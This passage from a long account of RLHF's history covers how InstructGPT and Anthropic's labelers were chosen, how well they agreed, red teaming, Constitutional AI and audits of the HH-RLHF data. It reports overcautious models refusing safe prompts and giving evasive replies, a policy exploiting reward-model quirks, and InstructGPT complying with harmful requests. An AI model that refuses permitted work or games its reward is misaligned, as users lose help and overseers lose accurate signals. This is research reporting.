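Some customers' prompts were violent, sexual or political. The researchers therefore wanted labelers who would notice when a text might upset someone, including someone unlike themselves. They judged candidates in four ways:

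1. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of prompts and answers, and the researchers measured how often these flags matched their own.
2. Candidates ranked several model answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own choices.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for tact. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and took the average.
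4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging, 75% agreement on ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Ouyang and colleagues call these cutoffs "soft" and say they made the final choice subjectively, using anonymized results. The question about cultural groups had no pass mark. The researchers wanted a team that could recognize offense in many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group, so they asked applicants what they knew. They don't say how many people applied or how many met the cutoffs.

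If only a fifth of the text was sensitive, a candidate who never flagged anything would have matched the researchers 80% of the time and met the flagging cutoff.

The 75% cutoff for ranking looks stricter, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons in the Reddit project. But on a test of 100 comparisons, a candidate whose long-run agreement with the researchers was 73% would still have more than a one in three chance of reaching 75% by luck.

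All three scores also depended on the researchers' own judgment, so the test favored people who shared it.

### Writing the first prompts and answers

The researchers needed prompts phrased as requests to train a first model, but customers seldom wrote these for the original GPT-3, so the labelers made them up. They invented some tasks freely. For other prompts, they wrote an instruction with several worked examples, such as a request to judge the mood of tweets, followed by tweets and their moods. They also wrote prompts for uses that companies had described when applying for API access. A separate labeler first turned those descriptions into vague tasks to keep the applicants anonymous.

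Labelers then wrote the answers as demonstrations. The training set had 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, including 11,295 prompts that labelers had written themselves. The prompts were less varied than the total implies, because the researchers made several training examples from one instruction by combining it with different worked examples. Most answers were short, and half of those written for the labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer, about a dozen words.

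The first model trained this way went into beta testing in early 2021. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models, where OpenAI displayed a notice that it might train on what they typed. The researchers collected these requests, taking no more than about 200 from each customer, and labelers removed personal details. Customers wrote 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used for ranking and all 31,144 used for reinforcement learning.

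Labelers didn't know where a customer planned to use an answer, so they had to guess the purpose from the prompt alone and skip prompts that were too unclear. They were also supposed to skip prompts on subjects they didn't know, although some used a translation service for simple prompts in foreign languages. None of them was a programmer, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), Scale AI's write-up of a talk by Long Ouyang. InstructGPT still learned to answer some questions about code.

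### Ranking up to nine answers

For each of the 33,207 ranking prompts, a labeler saw four to nine answers. The labeler rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. The labeler then sorted the answers from best to worst, with ties for answers of similar quality.

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. A labeler who reads nine answers instead of four reads a little over twice as much and supplies six times as many comparisons. The training set must have contained between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped the ties.

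The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers carry less information than 36 separate judgments. Once a labeler has put A above B and B above C, the choice between A and C is settled. Nine answers can go in 362,880 orders, so a ranking conveys about 18.5 bits, roughly half of what 36 independent choices could. A single mistake can also affect several pairs. If a labeler misreads the best answer and puts it last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong.

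At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, as if they were unrelated. The reward model then overfit, meaning that it fitted its training data too closely and did worse on new data, after seeing the data only once. In a ranking of nine, each answer belongs to eight pairs, so training adjusted the reward model to the same text up to eight separate times. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and making one adjustment based on their average:

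loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log P(answer ranked higher is preferred)

P comes from the same preference formula as before, and training minimizes the loss. The reward model scores each of the nine answers once, and the 36 gaps between pairs are calculated from those nine scores. This took much less computing, stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much better at predicting choices it hadn't trained on. Dividing by the number of pairs also prevents a ranking of nine answers from counting six times as much as a ranking of four.

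### Helpful first, then truthful and harmless

The researchers revised the labelers' instructions during the project and reversed them on one point. Labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because this was what the researchers "really care about".

Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when a model should refuse a request, which they left for later work. Different uses carry different risks, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests.

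The final instructions told labelers that for most tasks "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful". The exception was an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, labelers were to consider which answer they would want from a customer assistant. The instructions also gave specific examples: an answer shouldn't assume that "football" means the American game, and it should reject the premise if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail.

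Labelers judged the finished policy by different priorities from those the reward model had learned. Because of the earlier priorities, InstructGPT usually did what users asked even when the result could cause harm, which the researchers call perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When told to write something toxic, it produced text that was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

InstructGPT's milder habit of hedging on simple questions may also come from the labelers' instructions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. It listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns, then said the pumpkin might be obliterated. The researchers had told labelers to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favor hedging.

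Some faults had a different kind of origin. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the false premise and suggested several reasons. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises.

Early in the project, labelers also marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer contained violence or insulted a protected group.

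### Higher agreement without screening

The training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as labelers had on the Reddit summaries, even though the tasks were now far more varied. The researchers also hired held-out labelers through Upwork and Scale AI. These labelers took no screening test and produced no training data, and they agreed with one another 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. Under the earlier error model, these rates imply that each training labeler was right about 84% of the time and each held-out labeler about 87%.

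The gap of almost five points is probably too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that screening was useless, because the two groups may have faced choices of different difficulty. Most training comparisons were between answers from models trained on the same demonstrations. The held-out labelers evaluated different models, including GPT-3, whose worst answers are easy to spot. People selected for noticing offense may also find more to disagree about.

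Ouyang and colleagues don't test these explanations. They also don't report how often either group agreed with the researchers once the work began. Those rates would help show whether the unscreened labelers were applying the intended standard or a simpler one of their own.

### What the labelers preferred

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% ± 3% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71% ± 4%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying to write the best such prompt, and they used the one with the higher reward-model score. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included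 made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

The researchers also trained GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, using about a million examples from each. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than one trained only on the roughly 13,000 demonstrations the labelers had written. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time.

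The researchers think this is because academic collections favor tasks that software can grade, such as classification and short-answer questions. These made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. The labelers' advantage may have come mainly from writing about the kinds of tasks customers requested. The experiment doesn't show that carefully selected labelers wrote better demonstrations than other people would have for the same prompts.

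The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. To test further whether the preferences carried over to other people, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the rankings of four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The reward models predicted 69.6% ± 0.9% of the choices made by the left-out groups, compared with 72.4% ± 0.4% of those made by the groups they were trained on.

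A drop of less than three points suggests that the reward model had learned little that was specific to individual labelers, though it might still have learned preferences specific to the whole pool. All five groups had passed the same test and followed the same researchers' instructions, and even the held-out labelers came from the same two sources. OpenAI acknowledged the need for more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree about what a model should do.

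### Whose preferences the model learned

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues describe several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The labelers wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. The researchers chose the labelers, wrote their instructions and settled hard cases in the chat room. Customers supplied most of the later prompts, and their interests may differ from those of their own users, for instance if a customer wants to keep people on its website for as long as possible. The customers also weren't typical of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

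The researchers don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences, and they think one model can't satisfy everyone. They suggest building models that particular groups could adjust to their own values, though these could still affect people outside the group. They also note that, to save money, most rankings came from a single labeler, so the data seldom show where labelers would have disagreed. They add that when a text mainly affects a minority, giving that minority's preferences extra weight may be better than following the average labeler.

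Nineteen labelers answered an anonymous survey about themselves:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 50% male, 44% female, 6% nonbinary or other |
| Nationality | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American, about 5% each from seven other countries |
| Ethnicity (some gave more than one) | 53% Southeast Asian, 32% White, 16% Latinx, 11% Black, 5% East Asian |
| Age | 74% under 35, none 65 or over |
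| Education | 89% with at least an undergraduate degree, including 37% with a master's |

These percentages describe very few people. The 17% who were American, for example, were three people. The figure for Southeast Asians is probably too high, because the list of ethnicities had no South Asian category and some of the four Bangladeshis may have picked Southeast Asian instead. The published results don't cover income, religion, politics or how much of the labeling each person did.

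### Testing the models with opinion polls

A year later, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the options with how 60 groups of Americans had answered.

Their score takes into account how far apart two answers are. With N options in order, it is

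score = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where the distance is the average number of steps by which one set of answers would have to shift to match the other. Suppose that on a four-option question everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always picks the next option, "a fair amount", is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

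The original GPT-3's answers were closest to those of moderates and people with low incomes, while the answers of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off people. The table compares GPT-3 with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

| Group of Americans | GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
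| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The later model was a worse match for every group in the table, including liberals, although the decline was smaller for them. Santurkar and colleagues trace much of the decline to overconfidence. People within any group disagree, while text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it approved of Joe Biden with over 99% probability, a level of agreement that no real group of Democrats would show.

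Santurkar and colleagues observed that the tuned models best matched the opinions of groups similar to the labelers in the InstructGPT survey. They also noted that no surveyed labeler was 65 or over, and that the models reflected older people's opinions poorly. But they warned in a footnote against inferring who the labelers were from a model's opinions, because the data and labelers behind OpenAI's commercial models were not public. OpenAI had said that the models it deployed in January 2022 used the same human feedback data as the published ones, but text-davinci-003 came out ten months later and may have used more data.

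The resemblance is also weaker than it looks. It holds for education, but the labeler survey has no results on income or politics to compare. Everyone in the poll groups was American, while only three of the labelers who answered the survey were. The untuned models, which no labeler had influenced, also matched older people poorly. The AI company AI21 Labs had tuned one of its models on human feedback too, and that model's opinions stayed close to those of the untuned models, so whatever caused the shift in OpenAI's models, human feedback doesn't always produce it.

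Research on other companies' reward models also makes it hard to argue that RLHF by its nature favors educated liberals. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) put many of the same poll questions to seven openly available reward models and found that they agreed best with people from the American South who had less formal education. The models ranked demographic groups in broadly similar orders, though their rankings by education varied more. This doesn't contradict the result for OpenAI's models, because these reward models learned from different data and Elle scored their rewards directly instead of testing a policy.

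### What can be traced to the labelers

Experiments that change only the source of the feedback can show where a model's opinions came from, while comparing a finished model with a poll can't. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) describes models tuned on ratings from different groups of people. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised a score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White people's ratings instead of Black people's raised it by 0.046. Women's ratings led to slightly less toxic text than men's. The differences were small but consistent across seven kinds of model, so the choice of labelers can affect how a model responds.

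A small majority among labelers may also become a large one in the model. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used poll questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They trained models on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's. On questions covered in training, the models gave the larger group's answer even more often than it appeared in the training data. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction but by less. The effect was weakest when training ended with a form of reinforcement learning, and it largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

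In principle, RLHF can make a model nearly certain about something that divides its labelers. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer answer A to answer B. The preference formula then sets the reward gap at the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or 0.405. InstructGPT's training gave a weight of 0.02 to the penalty for straying from the starting model. If training fully optimized the reward and this penalty alone, it would multiply the starting model's odds of A over B by exp(0.405/0.02), or roughly 600 million. Real training stops far short of this.

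However, labelers can pass on their opinions only where the data involve opinions. About 9% of the InstructGPT demonstration prompts asked for opinionated content, and 0.3% asked for a moral judgment. For the ranking prompts, the figures were about 8% and 1%.

The demonstrations may have mattered more than the rankings. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how models' positions on topics such as immigration and abortion changed during training. Training on demonstrations shifted these positions quickly, and later training on comparisons usually changed them less. Two answers to the same question often take the same side, so choosing between them conveys little about values. In one experiment, however, reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT raised the average probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20.

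A model gets some of its values from pretraining rather than from labelers or researchers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on identical preference data but started from two different language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When the reward models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version favored words about relationships. Overcoming the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more, and with a third starting model a gap remained even then. InstructGPT's training set had more comparisons than this, but they came from only 33,207 rankings, so they may have done less to override the values its reward model inherited from GPT-3.

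Testing how much the forty labelers' own views mattered would require training the same GPT-3 on demonstrations and rankings by forty different people following the same instructions. Without that experiment, it isn't fair to attribute the political lean of OpenAI's later models to the labelers. There is a better case that the researchers' instructions caused InstructGPT's readiness to obey harmful requests, and probably its hedging when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin.

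## 2021 to 2022: Anthropic's crowdworkers and the helpfulness and harmlessness data

Anthropic assessed its crowdworkers after they had started working, whereas OpenAI tested the InstructGPT labelers before giving them work. Anthropic invited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to talk to its models, identified those who accounted for most of the conversations, and then read what they had written.

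Anthropic wanted a general-purpose assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", a definition from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). A helpful assistant does the task concisely and asks for any details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its confidence or abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory statements and politely declines to help with dangerous acts. The researchers chose these words because they are easy to remember and seem to cover most of what people want. They expected the three aims to conflict at times, most obviously when a user asks for help hurting someone else, and noted that ideas of harm vary between people and cultures.

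Anthropic's first assistant needed no labels. Two of the researchers wrote 14 invented conversations with a good assistant, about 4,600 words in total. When a language model was given these conversations before a user's message, it replied like the assistant in them. The team then trained a copy of the model to behave the same way without being given the conversations.

To go further, the researchers needed comparisons. They had found that models learned more from comparisons than from imitation on tasks where answers range from worse to better, but that comparisons made little difference where answers are simply right or wrong, such as code that either passes its tests or fails. They also needed fewer paid labels if they first trained the reward model on public data, such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and reverted vandalism on Wikipedia.

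### Two replies at every turn

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic's labelers compared replies during their own conversations with the model, whereas OpenAI's labelers had judged answers to prompts usually written by somebody else. Anthropic's labelers typed any question or request they liked, the model produced two replies, and they marked on a scale which one they preferred and how strongly. The conversation then continued from the reply they had picked. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

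The researchers dropped every choice that a labeler had marked with the weakest preference, and gave all the others equal weight.

The task had two versions. For the helpfulness data, labelers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and chose the *more harmful* reply. The reward model then learned to score the other reply higher. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that labelers could fully explore a weakness in the model, which suited the company's research on harmful behavior.

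| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The first assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

The roughly 162,000 comparisons would have come from about 40,000 conversations. Anthropic released most of the data publicly, and researchers know it as HH-RLHF.

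### A new model every week

The data in the last row of the table took about five weeks to collect. Roughly once a week, the researchers added the newest comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies from scratch, and gave the new policies to the labelers. They called this "online" training, but it was a fast form of batched collection, since the data and reward model stayed fixed while each policy trained.

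They did this because their reward models were least reliable on the best replies. In one experiment, they split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy to maximize the first model's scores. For a while, the two models' scores rose together. Later the first model's scores kept rising but the second's no longer kept pace, a sign that the policy was exploiting quirks of the first. New comparisons between good replies should help with this, though labelers' choices in such comparisons are also harder to predict. The final reward model matched labelers' choices 74% of the time on replies from the first assistant and 67% on replies from the RLHF models.

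Labelers clearly preferred a policy trained on an even mixture of the three kinds of data to one trained on the same number of comparisons from the first assistant alone. The most likely reason is that the mixture included comparisons between better replies. But Bai and colleagues caution that the group of labelers changed during the project and probably got better, so the later comparisons may also have had better labels.

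### Choosing labelers by how they wrote

Anthropic first opened the task to Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who held Amazon's "Masters" qualification. Workers from the general and international pools had done worse in spot checks, although the researchers never studied this systematically. About 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, judging mainly their sophistication and variety, and put the workers who did well on a list of "select" workers. They also banned a few people whose work was very poor.

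Anthropic hired more labelers through Upwork after a similarly light check. The select group eventually had about 30 members, roughly half from each platform. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons, averaging around four to six times as many per person as the Upwork workers. Mechanical Turk paid by the task, which rewarded speed, while Upwork paid by the hour. A second, larger group of Mechanical Turk workers mostly did red teaming, on a less regular schedule.

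Anthropic didn't require workers in either group to match its researchers' choices, whereas candidates for InstructGPT's labeling team had to do so on about three-quarters of items. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and led interesting conversations would also judge the replies better. A page of someone's writing is also much quicker to assess than a set of their labels.

The researchers don't report testing this guess directly, and one of their findings counts against it. They had labelers review one another's conversations and considered using each person's performance as a reviewer to estimate the quality of that person's own conversations. The estimates matched the researchers' spot checks poorly. If good writers were reliably good judges, the estimates should have matched better, though the reviewing scores may have been too noisy to show the relationship.

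### Agreement of 63%

When the researchers did check labels afterward, they agreed with their labelers only about 63% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, this is 0.26, compared with 0.46 for OpenAI's researchers and labelers on the Reddit summaries. With about 320 comparisons, the standard error is less than three percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap with OpenAI. If the researchers and labelers were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each group was right about 75% of the time.

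*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) cites this figure alongside InstructGPT's 72.6% as evidence that preference data contain many mistakes. But InstructGPT's figure measures agreement among labelers. The Reddit project's 73% is a fairer comparison because it measures agreement between researchers and labelers.

Bai and colleagues call their agreement rate poor and give several reasons for accepting it. They had expected from the start that many varied comparisons from lightly supervised people would be about as useful as a smaller set that they had checked closely. They also tried the usual checks, but these didn't suit open conversation because every conversation was different and the models kept changing. When labelers reviewed each other's choices, those who often raised difficult subjects, such as contract law, tended to get lower agreement scores because two sophisticated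 replies are harder to tell apart. The scores could therefore have made labelers who stuck to simple requests, such as recipes, look better than those who 
asked harder questions.

This is a good objection to ranking labelers by agreement. It is a weaker excuse for the 63% figure, since the researchers could still have given their select workers a few hundred identical comparisons, as OpenAI did for WebGPT.

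The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did on the same comparisons, even though it had learned from the labelers. As with the Reddit summaries, fitting one scoring rule to many noisy choices probably averaged out some of the mistakes. The model also picked the better reply 86% of the time on a separate set of test questions that Anthropic's researchers had written. A Google team had found that people averaged 75% on the same set.

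The reward model's worst errors on that test were all failures of honesty. In one reply to a question about how American presidential elections work, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a search engine. The other reply gave a fluent explanation with the wrong number of electors, and the reward model scored it much higher. Bai and colleagues point out that people had written both replies, so neither resembled the model-written text the reward model was trained on. From other examples, they concluded that labelers stop penalizing a model's errors once those errors become subtle enough.

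### Short instructions, then longer ones

Bai and colleagues left "helpful" and "harmful" largely undefined in the instructions. They wanted to test whether the training method worked, and didn't think researchers alone should decide how an assistant ought to behave. They suggested that an independent organization with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could one day produce a dataset for that purpose. They also thought human feedback was most useful where people have strong intuitions that are hard to write down, and a long rulebook would have replaced those intuitions with the researchers' own.

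Labelers had more guidance than this implies. For the helpfulness task, a short pop-up linked to a longer page, which asked labelers to consider whether a reply was "a thoughtful, honest, and reasonable attempt" to help them and went through examples. If someone asked what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta would cost and the model named an exact price, labelers were never to reward it, because the model had no access to fares. A good reply would admit this and still offer a rough estimate. The select workers also heard from the researchers every day on Slack, where they discussed hard cases. One message suggested asking the model nonsense questions, such as why machine screws are important in cooking pasta, and rewarding it for objecting.

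The longer page warned that the model often made up websites and said to treat any link "with great suspicion". Labelers still often chose replies with links that didn't work, even though a dead link takes seconds to check and was one of the easiest errors to catch. The researchers hadn't expected labelers to do much checking. Anthropic's labelers would have had to leave the conversation to check a source, while OpenAI's WebGPT labelers could see the quoted sources next to the answer.

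### Why refusing was so easy to learn

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did far worse than chance on the harmlessness data, and the reverse was also true. This makes sense because the most useful reply to a dangerous request is usually the most harmful one. Training reward models on both kinds of data solved much of the problem, and larger models handled the mixture better.

The policies were harder to balance. Early in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated answer to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A policy could score well on harmlessness just by recognizing a risky request and writing something like "I can't answer that," while helpfulness took much more skill. The researchers found that the policy had already reached the top of the range on harmlessness but still had plenty of room to improve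 on helpfulness.

The rule about choosing the more harmful reply made this worse. If a labeler asked for help with a crime and the model offered one reply that assisted and another that kindly explained why it wouldn't, the labeler picked the first, and the conversation continued from there. The reward model learned that the second reply was better but had no example of how the conversation might have continued after it. The data therefore taught the model very little beyond what to avoid. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant more like a "hostage negotiator", who stays in the conversation and tries to change the other person's mind.

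Anthropic's researchers reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they advised other laboratories to have labelers choose the better reply. But in early trials, labelers who were trying to provoke bad behavior found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply, and some made mistakes.

### The red team

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) covers 38,961 attempts to provoke harmful responses from the model. They were made by 324 people in the United States, 307 from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. For each attempt, the labelers wrote a short plan, talked to the model for about four turns, and rated their success from 0 to 4. They could choose subjects they felt able to handle. Again, the researchers let them decide what counted as harmful.

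The models came in three sizes and four kinds: a plain language model, one prompted with the sample conversations, one that showed only the least harmful of 16 possible replies, and one trained with RLHF. Labelers didn't know which kind they were talking to. According to the reward model's scores, larger RLHF models were harder to provoke into harmful replies, while size made no clear difference for the other kinds. The models that showed the least harmful of 16 replies were the hardest to provoke at any size, apparently because they tended to be evasive.

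About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, averaging more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. A few labelers padded their totals by reusing a template and changing a word or two each time. Mechanical Turk paid a fixed amount for every five conversations, so repetition was a sensible way to earn more. Anthropic's check on its select workers for sophistication and variety would have caught this, but a check on agreement might have missed it.

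The researchers also tested whether people agree on what a successful attempt is. Three reviewers from Upwork rated each of 1,000 conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of the person who had made the attempt. Agreement, measured with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. The second figure rose to 0.55 when they left out the person who had made the attempt, so the reviewers agreed with one another somewhat better than with that person.

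Some disagreements were probably about facts rather than values. A labeler without training in chemistry can't tell whether technical instructions would work, and Ganguli and colleagues didn't know who had the expertise to judge such replies. In their own informal tests, they also found successful kinds of attack that never appeared among the labelers' 38,961 attempts.

### Replacing the harmlessness labels

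By December 2022, Anthropic had developed a training method that used no human labels for harmlessness. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) explained that the earlier assistant had become evasive because labelers had rewarded evasive answers. They also argued that even if a laboratory publishes tens of thousands of labels, nobody can read and summarize them all, while a page of written principles is easier to inspect and quicker to change.

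The researchers wrote a separate set of 16 principles for each of two training stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful request. It then criticized its answer in light of a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
2. The new model wrote two replies to each harmful request. Another model read the pair, along with a principle, and judged which was better. One principle asked which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

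These judgments became 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers combined them with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people, trained a reward model on both sets, and used it for reinforcement learning. People had written 42,496 of the harmful requests during earlier red teaming, and a model wrote the rest.

Unlike a labeler's click, a model's judgment comes with a probability. Under the preference formula, a 99% probability that reply A is better corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% probability to a gap of 0.4. Using these probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0% or 100%. When the judging model reasoned in writing before it answered, however, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the policy learned to give extreme responses. The researchers therefore lowered any probability above 60% to 60% and raised any below 40% to 40%, which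 limited the score gap for any single judgment to 0.4.

In the final tests, labelers found the new models less harmful than those trained on human harmlessness labels, and the new models almost never refused without an explanation. But the comparison favored the new models, because the test labelers had different instructions from the people who produced the human labels. Those labels came from the earlier period, when labelers were told only to pick the more harmful reply. For the new tests, the researchers hired labelers through Surge AI, the vendor that had supplied most of WebGPT's labelers, and told them to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The results show that written principles can produce a less evasive assistant, but not that a model judges harm better than people who have the same instructions.

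The change also moved influence from several hundred labelers, who had each applied their own idea of harm, to the handful of researchers who wrote the principles. The researchers described their process as fairly ad hoc and recommended that a wider group rewrite the principles in future.

### Reading the harmless replies

The released data became one of the most widely used sets of human preferences, and several teams have since looked at what is in it. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read a random tenth of the 42,000 conversations in the harmlessness data, looking at the replies that counted as the more harmless ones. They sorted them into three groups:

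| Preferred reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Harmless only because the model failed, for example by writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

Most of this follows from the design of the task. The labels record which of two replies was worse, and a labeler can judge that correctly even when both are terrible. Labelers had also steered each conversation toward harm, so good replies became rarer as it went on. The harmful share may be somewhat too high, because some labelers had asked innocent questions, such as what the model would write in alphabet soup. The audit relied on the labelers' view of what was harmful and required a refusal or a warning, so an ordinary answer about soup may have counted as harmful. Only one author read each conversation.

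A model trained on such data can learn that saying it doesn't understand is a safe response. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older, smaller models with no previous safety training on the data. A version of GPT-2 trained on the helpfulness part alone refused almost nothing. When trained on the full data, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts but also 34% of safe ones, and the word "sorry" appeared in a fifth of its outputs. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, so some of the responses they counted may have been apologies for not understanding.

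Refusals also depended on which group the prompt mentioned. When the researchers changed only the name of the group in safe prompts about discrimination, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of the prompts about African Americans and 20% of those about older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness data, and "old" and "young" in the helpfulness data, so the model had probably learned to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of danger. Removing every example that mentioned a group reduced refusals of safe prompts by about 11 points, but it also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts by about 12, so the model may just have become less cautious overall.

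*Preference learning in shades of gray* found that, in the dataset as a whole, whether a reply was a refusal did little to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. Nearly three quarters of the data concern helpfulness, where refusing is presumably a disadvantage, and this may cancel out any advantage it has in the harmlessness data. The paper also found that more toxic replies were more likely to be rejected, though the toxicity of preferred and rejected replies overlapped a lot.

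### How many labels are wrong

Estimates of the share of wrong labels vary a good deal. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed the 25% that the model disagreed with. A policy trained on the original labels beat its starting model 51.0% of the time, and one trained on the altered labels did so 55.7% of the time, so the reversals seem to have fixed more labels than they broke. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* puts the share of wrong labels at 39%.

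Anthropic's original 63% agreement rate is roughly consistent with either figure. It implies that about 25% of labels were wrong if the researchers erred as often as the labelers, and 37% if the researchers were always right. This confirms the figures only loosely, because in all three numbers a close call counts as an error whenever the judge happens to disagree with the label.

Many of the choices between replies in these data were close. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) randomly reversed labels in several datasets and measured how quickly reward models lost confidence. They lost it sooner on Anthropic's data than on most of the others, which could mean that many of Anthropic's labels were already wrong. But the paper also reports that Anthropic's pairs of replies were much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, another of the datasets, and a reward model should be less sure about similar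 replies even if every label is correct.

In July 2026, Song, Watson and colleagues, in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for individual mislabeled comparisons. They showed a language model one labeled comparison and measured how much this changed its prediction for a similar one. A second model then decided whether labels that fit badly with their neighbors were wrong. This found errors at about 2.2 times the rate of a random search. Correcting or removing the suspicious labels before training raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points overall. They scored all 160,800 training comparisons but flagged only a few percent, so the result is weak evidence of what fixing a quarter of the labels would do.

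People can agree closely on the same conversations when they answer a different question. For *Value Imprint* (2024), five researchers labeled 6,501 of the preferences by the human values they expressed, with an agreement of 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance. They had a written list of values and had discussed examples over several rounds before starting, whereas Anthropic had deliberately given its labelers neither a definition nor that kind of training. Identifying a value is also easier than deciding which of two decent replies is better.

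### A taste for agreement

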